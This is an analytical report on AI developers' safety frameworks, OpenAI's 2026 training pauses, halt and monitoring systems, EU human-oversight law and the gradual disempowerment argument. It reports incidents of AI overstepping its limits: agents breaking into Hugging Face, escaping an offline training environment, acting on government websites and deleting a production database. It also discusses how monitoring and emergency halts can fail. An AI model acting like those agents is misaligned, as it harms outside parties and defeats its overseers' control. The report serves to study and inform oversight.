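The Pentagon can revise or waive its directive on autonomous weapons without asking Congress. AI developers have even more freedom because they write their own safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

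AI developers' safety frameworks are voluntary, but they increasingly have legal weight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and observe that new laws treat such frameworks as a way to hold developers to account. A company that weakens its framework may therefore also weaken the standard regulators apply to it.

### What a capability threshold triggers

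A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability that a model might gain, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. The developer tests its models for that ability, and a positive result triggers extra safeguards or a halt.

| Developer | First version | Later version | Who can make exceptions | Does the duty depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards for the next level are not ready (2023) | Publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports; list stricter measures as advice to the whole industry (2026) | Anthropic, by revising the policy | Yes, and an appendix now covers competitors |
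| OpenAI | No release at "high" risk, no further development at "critical" (2023) | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical (2025) | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee | Yes, since 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Hold back a model, or add other precautions, if safeguards are not ready (2024) | Safety review before release, and before large-scale internal use in AI research (2025) | Google's internal safety councils | Yes, since 2025 |

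The two versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are similar but differ in how much they leave to judgement. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, describes limits on both deployment and development that depended on a model's risk level. An early commentary, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the separate thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further. Under the current *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what would be sufficient, but the company's leadership can reject its advice.

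A High rating delays a release, but only a Critical rating requires safeguards against these risks during development. The most serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026 happened during testing and mainly involved a research model that the company never planned to release.

### Which revisions loosened the rules

| Date | Revision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic replaces broad safety levels with specific thresholds, and says it might lower safeguards if a rival passes one without them | Clearer, with a looser exception |
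| February 2025 | Google DeepMind recommends security levels, but says its own adoption may depend on other developers | Mixed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion from the risks it tracks, and lets itself adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes some sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security must stop | Looser |
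| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and models that resist shutdown | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to stop, and adds risk reports with outside review | Looser on stopping, tighter on reporting |
| May 2026 | OpenAI adds a separate framework for complying with Californian and European law | Clearer |
| November 2026 | OpenAI describes offline training and a safety review between stages | Tighter |

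*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in April 2025 that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. By contrast, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own list of critical risks five months later.

Anthropic made the most disputed change in February 2026. Its earlier policies had committed it not to go ahead with a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by Anthropic's own roadmap and risk reports. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

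*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, argues that the old commitment was never as firm as it looked, because the company could always revise the policy and had warned in it that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has abandoned a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far the company broke its word. He identifies Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, as an advocate of replacing them with aspirational goals.

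GovAI thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow. It values the new reports, even though they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without offering anything in return.

The argument from competition has some merit, because a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But all three developers now make their commitments depend at least partly on what others do, so one careless company could give the other two a reason to relax theirs. A public promise is also useful because breaking it is embarrassing. Anthropic avoided much of that embarrassment by withdrawing its promise before it became hard to keep.

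Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, four and a half months after version 3.0, whereas the first version lasted 13 months. Frequent revision lets a policy keep up with the technology, but makes it harder for outsiders to know which commitments apply to which model.

### How much of the developers' work AI now does

All three frameworks have treated the ability to do AI research as a dangerous capability in itself. If models carry out most of the research, fewer people see each step, and models may improve faster than anyone can test them.

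In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About one change in eight went ahead without that help. The 88% probably covers very different kinds of involvement. A person who wrote a one-line instruction may count the same as one who rewrote half the result, and neither necessarily checked the finished code. If Google doubled its number of code changes and the share stayed at 88%, the number that went ahead with nobody steering or contributing would also double.

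Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Measuring oversight would help most in judging whether people still have control, because AI's share of the work doesn't show how well people supervise it. Anthropic also plans to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them access similar to its own risk teams'.

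In November, an outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research showed the limits of such access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That reason is plausible, but readers cannot check METR's conclusions without the evidence, and this matters because Anthropic's policy now relies more on transparency than on a promise to stop.

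### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got past restrictions and acted without permission on outside systems. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had already suspended staff access to a long-running model after milder failures that its tests had not predicted, then restored limited access with closer monitoring. It described this in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the day it discovered the attack.

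OpenAI then stopped running its most capable ("frontier") models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates this pause to late July. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

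The framework's role in this pause is not entirely clear. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and that the company now thought an unreleased model called Astra presented a Critical cybersecurity risk. But OpenAI reached that view on 7 August, after the pause had begun, and Astra had not taken part in the attack. The company probably paused as much because of the attack as because a model had reached the threshold. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework, most of which dates from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

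Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. In August it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to all use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which can alert staff. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so people would increasingly supervise models that supervise other models.

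The second pause came after an agent in training reached the internet on 20 September from an environment that was supposed to be offline. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to end the run by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

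OpenAI first stopped only that run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. It later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. It also permanently abandoned the run and planned a new one with better alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend).

The two pauses show that a developer can stop alone for at least a week or two despite competition, but they provide little evidence about whether it could stop for a year. Axios reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether, and that Anthropic believed its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic had by then disclosed three incidents of its own, though in those a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet while its instructions described a simulation.

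*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that some security experts doubt advanced AI was the main problem and think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, blamed both missing controls and models that had improved faster than expected. If the experts are right, ordinary network security would have helped more than better capability thresholds.

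### Offline training, safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the controls OpenAI adopted in response to these incidents. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the fullest account of it. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, behind several independent barriers. OpenAI continually tests those barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them.

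OpenAI moves a model through three stages. During research, the model stays in isolation. Employees then use it for real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Finally, OpenAI releases it to the public. Before each move, a safety review examines the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold the release if the evidence is weak.

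OpenAI calls the move to internal use a large change in risk, because the model's actions then directly affect the systems that the company uses to build and run its models. At this stage, the company relies on alignment and monitoring instead of isolation. By default, staff who use its coding agent must have an automated reviewer that sends risky actions back to them, similar to Claude's auto mode. The review before internal use may therefore matter more than the one before public release, though outsiders are less likely to see it. Legal duties are also narrower for internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

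OpenAI also wants safety cases: structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour nobody has seen before.

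The September incident tested one such argument. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. The argument also depended on a detected run stopping promptly, which did not happen. A written safety case cannot prevent such errors, but it let OpenAI identify which assumption had failed and gave the company a reason to stop other runs that depended on the same one.

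### Why a 35-second halt can still be too late

The new halt system, the Control Room, stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Output from frontier research models also stops if the Control Room fails. The delay occurs because the computers rely on a stored permission that they recheck only periodically. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

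This is the kind of control that the owner of the deleted Gmail messages lacked, since it works from outside the agent. But it helps only if someone gives the order in time. Stopping an action requires

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{halt}} < T_{\text{window}}$$

where the first three terms are the times needed to notice the action, decide to stop it and carry out the stop. The last is the short window, the time between the first sign of a harmful action and the moment it can no longer be stopped.

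| Case | Time to notice | Time to decide and halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 September, as it happened | Up to 15 minutes | 2 hours 33 minutes | About 2 hours 48 minutes |
| The same case, with the new halt ordered as soon as a person acknowledged the alert | Up to 15 minutes | 3 minutes 35 seconds | Under 19 minutes |
| OpenAI's August limits, with the new halt | Up to 30 minutes | 30 minutes 35 seconds | About 1 hour |

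The new system would have saved about two and a half hours in September. In the last row, the halt itself takes up about 1% of the total time. The August rules aim for an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects something suspicious, then give staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the activity. Making the halt instant would barely shorten the total unless people and detectors also became faster. OpenAI has since made the stop automatic when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the time staff spend deciding, provided the automatic stop works this time.

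Some actions finish before an emergency pause can take effect. An agent at PocketOS deleted a production database in nine seconds, while the halt alone takes about 35. The problem is worse in large research projects because many agents act at once. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem. If each took an action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions after the order to halt was given and before it took effect.

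Slow detection is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour found during tests and internal work, some of it on US government websites. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One case dated from July and involved the Philadelphia police department's website. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). With a delay that long, the speed of the halt made no difference.

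Another incident took about seven months to find. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts in July and found three cases. It missed a group of transcripts that it discovered only in August, while collecting material for METR, and these contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude reviewed without finding anything else as serious. This is reassuring about the past, but the second review relied on one of Anthropic's own models to recognise misbehaviour by others.

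OpenAI has promised to disclose incidents faster. Any employee can now report a suspected incident, and the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Of the six incidents it disclosed in September, the earliest happened the previous October. The new deadlines should shorten the delay between finding an incident and disclosing it, but not the time it takes to notice one.

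When detection may take weeks, control has to come mostly from limits that apply before a model acts. An agent that cannot reach the internet cannot harm an outside website, even if no one is monitoring it. The end of live internet access in training therefore probably does more for safety than the 35-second halt. But September's agent was also supposed to be offline, so developers still need detection in case the barriers fail.

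### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a developer would have to show at each limit that it had adequate safeguards before going further, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal leaves open where the limit should be and what counts as passing.

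The proposal addresses the weakness all three frameworks share. If each developer's restraint depends on what its rivals do, a common rule lets them all stop without any falling behind. It might also discourage developers from relaxing their own rules, because the others would notice.

A common rule needs a common measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, called pretraining. For a text of *N* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model gives each actual token *x* a probability *p* based on the tokens before it. The average penalty for poor predictions is called the loss, *L*:

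$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one such measure. A METR employee he quotes is unsure it is the right one but prefers it to computing power, since much recent progress seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently.

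Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and does not affect the score.

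The last objection seems the most serious, because a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the saved computing power for reinforcement learning. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in July, and the agent that reached the internet in September was undergoing it at the time. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore leave out the training that OpenAI had found most urgent to control. OpenAI proposes using the limit alongside other tests, so the proposal's effectiveness depends largely on whether those tests cover the finished model.

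Scores are also hard to compare because perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which rivals presumably can't use. Developers would need a shared text that none of them had trained on, and probably an outside body to run the test.

Any agreement between competitors to slow development also carries a legal risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown, and in September TechSpot reported that Altman's support for the call had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

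## European law on human oversight and on changes after approval

Unlike AI developers' own safety frameworks, the European Union's AI Act can be changed only by legislators. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its most demanding rules cover high-risk systems, which are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for uses that the Act lists in eight areas, including hiring, education and policing. The Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider does this check itself.

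The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because legislators postponed them in July 2026. Until the duties apply, people mainly rely on data protection law when software makes important decisions about them.

### What oversight has to include

The European Commission's *Article 14*, from its consolidated text of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this must be able to:

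- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

European law does not generally require a human in the loop. High-risk systems can act by themselves while a person watches, if that suits the risk, unless they perform remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, though this rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

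The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if using it as instructed may create a serious risk. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at work. The requirement for authority may prove important, because a reviewer who risks dismissal for departing from a forecast, as former naviHealth employees described, arguably has no authority to override it. Companies may interpret the requirement differently, since many simply point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*.

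The rule on automation bias is weaker because it covers only awareness. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that awareness is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A provider can warn of the bias in the manual, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, listed common mistaken assumptions about human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. One is that a decision isn't automated if a person makes the final choice. Another is that reviewers can disagree with the system in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's job centres could formally override software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but they had too many cases and too little training,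 and some managers discouraged or banned overrides.

The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume "automation by default" and supervise the system as if it acted alone. It also adopts four conditions for effective oversight: a means to intervene, enough information, the power to override, and intentions that fit the role. The AI Act covers the first three reasonably well but has no clear equivalent of the fourth. An experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending suggests that this gap matters. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

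A more basic question is whether adding a person helps. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that the Act assumes oversight works, gives no evidence for this, and leaves standards bodies to define oversight. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and when the AI was already better than the person, adding the person made the result worse. But a person who can stop a system or hear an appeal is still useful, even if they judge routine cases less accurately than the software does.

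### Intended purpose and the user who becomes a provider

Under the AI Act, the provider sets a system's intended purpose through its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A vendor that advertises automatic hiring therefore cannot easily claim later that its tool only advises recruiters.

A customer can take over the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the customer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chatbot and uses it to produce a ranked shortlist from a job description and a batch of CVs. The company has built a high-risk hiring system without altering the model. The original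 provider must then supply documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

The law is less clear when nobody decides to build such a tool. Suppose a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and HR staff begin using it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. Schnurr considers it uncertain whether this makes the company a provider. If it does, many employers would become providers without intending to, but if it does not, much of the work of choosing candidates could move to a system that nobody has assessed for hiring. AI agents add to the difficulty because they may take on a high-risk task while pursuing a broader goal. Schnurr finds Article 25 poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

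### When an update requires a new assessment

A change to a high-risk system already in use is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and the change either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of what may affect compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment, even if only the existing customer will use it. Schnurr notes that under general EU product guidance, the provider need not repeat tests on parts that the change does not affect.

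Providers can avoid this by planning ahead, as makers of medical AI can in the United States. If a system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider specified and assessed at the start do not count as substantial modifications. The definition covers only unplanned changes, so a provider can also plan for other updates, such as a new model, if it sets limits on how the system's performance may change. A broad plan therefore means fewer assessments later. For hiring tools, the provider writes the plan and carries out the assessment, so nobody outside the company has to approve the plan before the tool goes on sale.

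The rule also applies to each system separately. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first program's maker retrains it on newer patients, as its approved plan allows, and its scores become more accurate. But the alarm program was tested with the old scores and may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither program has had a substantial modification, although the ward has become less safe.

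### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

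The word "solely" allows an organisation to have an employee click to confirm each result and then argue that Article 22 does not apply. Wilson and colleagues think most uses of AI fall outside this protection because a person is involved somewhere. They use "humanwashing" for talk of human involvement that makes a system sound safer than it is.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union greatly narrowed that loophole. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a contract. Otherwise,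 the court reasoned, people would have no way to get an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

The ruling's test is how people use a score, not who signs the decision, but it sets no threshold for how much reliance is enough. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score almost always led to refusal, but people will follow many other tools less consistently. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet, the EU Court of Justice added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone does not meet this requirement.

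Legislators have been moving towards allowing more automation. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions but makes an exception for those "necessary" for a contract. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies rely on this exception even if a person could have made the same decision. Regulators have generally read "necessary" more strictly. The proposal is separate from the changes to the AI Act that legislators adopted in 2026.

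The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction on automating significant decisions with permission to do so on most legal grounds. The change took effect in February 2026. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. People must still be told about an automated decision and be able to challenge it and have a person intervene. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so having a person routinely click "approve" should not be enough to avoid these safeguards. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful.

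### A ranking tool that begins to reject people

Suppose the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply, and a retailer buys a tool that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for shop jobs. The first three steps are close to Schnurr's examples.

| Step | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters use the ranking and read the applications | Vendor's design duties and retailer's oversight duties apply | Article 22 does not apply if recruiters really decide |
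| The vendor installs a new model | Vendor needs a new assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | No change by itself |
| The retailer raises the cut-off score in the settings | Probably no new assessment if the vendor planned for this setting | Depends on whether recruiters still read the rest |
| Recruiters stop opening applications below the cut-off | Retailer may be failing in its oversight duties, but there is no clear trigger for a new assessment | Article 22 probably applies, because the score in effect decides |
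| The tool sends rejections by itself | Retailer probably becomes the provider and needs a new assessment | Article 22 applies |

The last row is debatable. Ranking and rejecting applicants both belong to the same listed use, and Schnurr notes that the law is unclear when a purpose grows within one such use. But the vendor assessed a tool whose mistakes a recruiter could catch, so removing the recruiter changes the conditions the assessment relied on. If the vendor had included automatic rejection in the intended purpose from the start, the retailer could switch it on without a new assessment, though under the GDPR it would still need one of the three exceptions. Consent is a doubtful exception because few applicants feel free to refuse. A British retailer could justify automatic rejection more easily, provided it offered the safeguards.

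Applicants are affected most when recruiters stop reading the lower-ranked applications. Rejecting those applications automatically after that mostly saves the recruiters some clicking. But recruiters can stop reading without anyone changing the software, so a rule about modifications is unlikely to cover this shift.

Small updates can also add up. Suppose the vendor retrains the model every month, and each new version lowers the share of qualified applicants over 50 who reach the shortlist by one percentage point. The vendor reviews any update that moves a group's rate by more than two points from the previous version. No update triggers a review, but after a year the rate has fallen by 12 points. If the vendor instead compared each version with the one it originally assessed, the decline would trigger a review in the third month.

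The legal definition supports the second comparison because it refers to the initial assessment, but it does not specify how often a provider should make that comparison. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of whether minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, though he warns that this would add to companies' compliance work. A vendor that already records results by group would have little extra work.

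### The new dates and systems already in use

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the current timetable in July 2026.

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

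According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission first proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after the necessary standards or guidance became available, and no later than the present dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead.

The official reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities. Companies would have had to comply at a higher cost and without knowing what regulators would accept. These are serious problems, particularly for small firms. Digital-rights groups opposed the package, saying it weakened protections. People assessed by these systems will wait 16 months longer for safeguards that legislators agreed on in 2024, and companies that prepared on time gain little from it. The fixed dates also do not guarantee that the standards will be ready. The Commission's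 guidance on monitoring systems after sale is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin.

Delay also increases the number of systems that escape the rules. Unless it is meant for public authorities, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that lawfully sells a single copy of its ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. A new model might well count as a significant design change, but switching on automatic rejection through an existing setting might not, because it changes the system's use rather than its design.

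This exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that would bring the tool under the Act. It may not last long for most AI products, since vendors update them often. It is likely to matter most for older software that nobody maintains closely.

The Omnibus also relaxed a duty that already applied to all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now must take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. The stricter requirement that high-risk systems have competent overseers remains, but it too applies only from the new dates.

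### Checking that it is still the same system

In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach proposes that company boards fill part of this gap. A system can keep its approval and its place on the risk register while its role changes, for instance when a tool meant to summarise documents starts screening them. Erpenbach recommends a "functional continuity review", in which the board periodically checks that the system still shapes the same decision, with the same risk and under the same duty, as when it was approved. A major model update, a new supplier or a connection to other software could also be a reason to reopen the approval.

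Such a review could detect that recruiters have stopped reading applications, a change that the AI Act's test for modifications would probably miss. The review would have to be periodic, because this change can happen without an update or a new supplier to prompt one. The proposal has not been tested, and boards have reasons not to examine a tool that saves money too closely. Directors also see little of the daily work, so they would need figures from the time of approval to compare with later ones.

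One such figure is how often people agree with the software, though it is as hard to interpret alone as the override rate for nH Predict. The EDPS cites an audit of Spain's VioGén system, which estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The retailer could record something more direct, such as the share of low-ranked applications that a recruiter opens. If that share fell from 60% when the board approved the tool to 5% two years later, the board would have good reason to reconsider its approval, even if the vendor had not changed the software.

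## The argument that society could lose control gradually

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee each high-risk AI system. A hospital, an insurer and a government department could all meet that requirement and together still hand over to AI much of the work that gives people influence over institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could leave humanity permanently unable to steer its own future, even if AI improves only in small steps.

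### Premises and conclusion

Their paper makes six claims, which come down to four premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without human work, thought and consent.
2. AI can increasingly replace that work and thought.
3. Competition rewards the companies and countries that make the replacement.
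4. When people lose influence in one domain, they find it harder to correct what goes wrong in the others.

The conclusion is that people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, and might never recover it.

The first premise is easy to overlook because every known society has needed people. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a dictator needs a security force, whose members can refuse an order or join a coup. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and tend to depend less on their citizens' cooperation. If AI companies' profits funded the state and machines guarded it, citizens might keep their votes but could no longer put pressure on the government by withholding taxes or labour. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has large oil revenues and a healthy democracy, so a state's source of income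 does not by itself determine how it treats people.

People could lose economic influence while getting richer. Household spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. If AI made the economy ten times larger while the household share fell to 14%, people would spend twice as much as today, but companies would have far less reason to care what households want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many struggle to afford necessities.

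Culture has depended on people too, since a set of ideas that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and consume content could keep such ideas going. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of the process, because it shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. Its main example is social media, where recommendation algorithms already influence which political messages spread.

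The tobacco industry illustrates the fourth premise. For decades it used its economic power to influence government policy and public attitudes, both of which might have restrained it.

### Why no AI has to seek power

Gradual disempowerment does not require a capable AI with its own goals to deceive its developers and seize control, as happens in the better-known scenario of a sudden takeover. A company automates because its rivals do, a ministry automates to save money, and a lonely person may prefer a patient chatbot to a busy friend. Each AI may do exactly what its user asked, so making individual systems obedient would not prevent a gradual loss of control. The forecasting program at naviHealth likewise had no aims of its own, and former employees blamed managers' targets for its influence.

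A gradual loss of control, unlike a takeover, may not include a hostile act that people could try to detect and stop. OpenAI's emergency halt would then have nothing to interrupt. Many of the steps toward losing control would also bring real benefits, such as faster growth, less crime and better public services, so the usual indicators could improve while people lost influence.

The process can begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone. If students avoid a profession because they expect AI to take it over, employers will soon have fewer qualified people to hire and more reason to buy the AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

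### Ownership, regulation and AI that helps people

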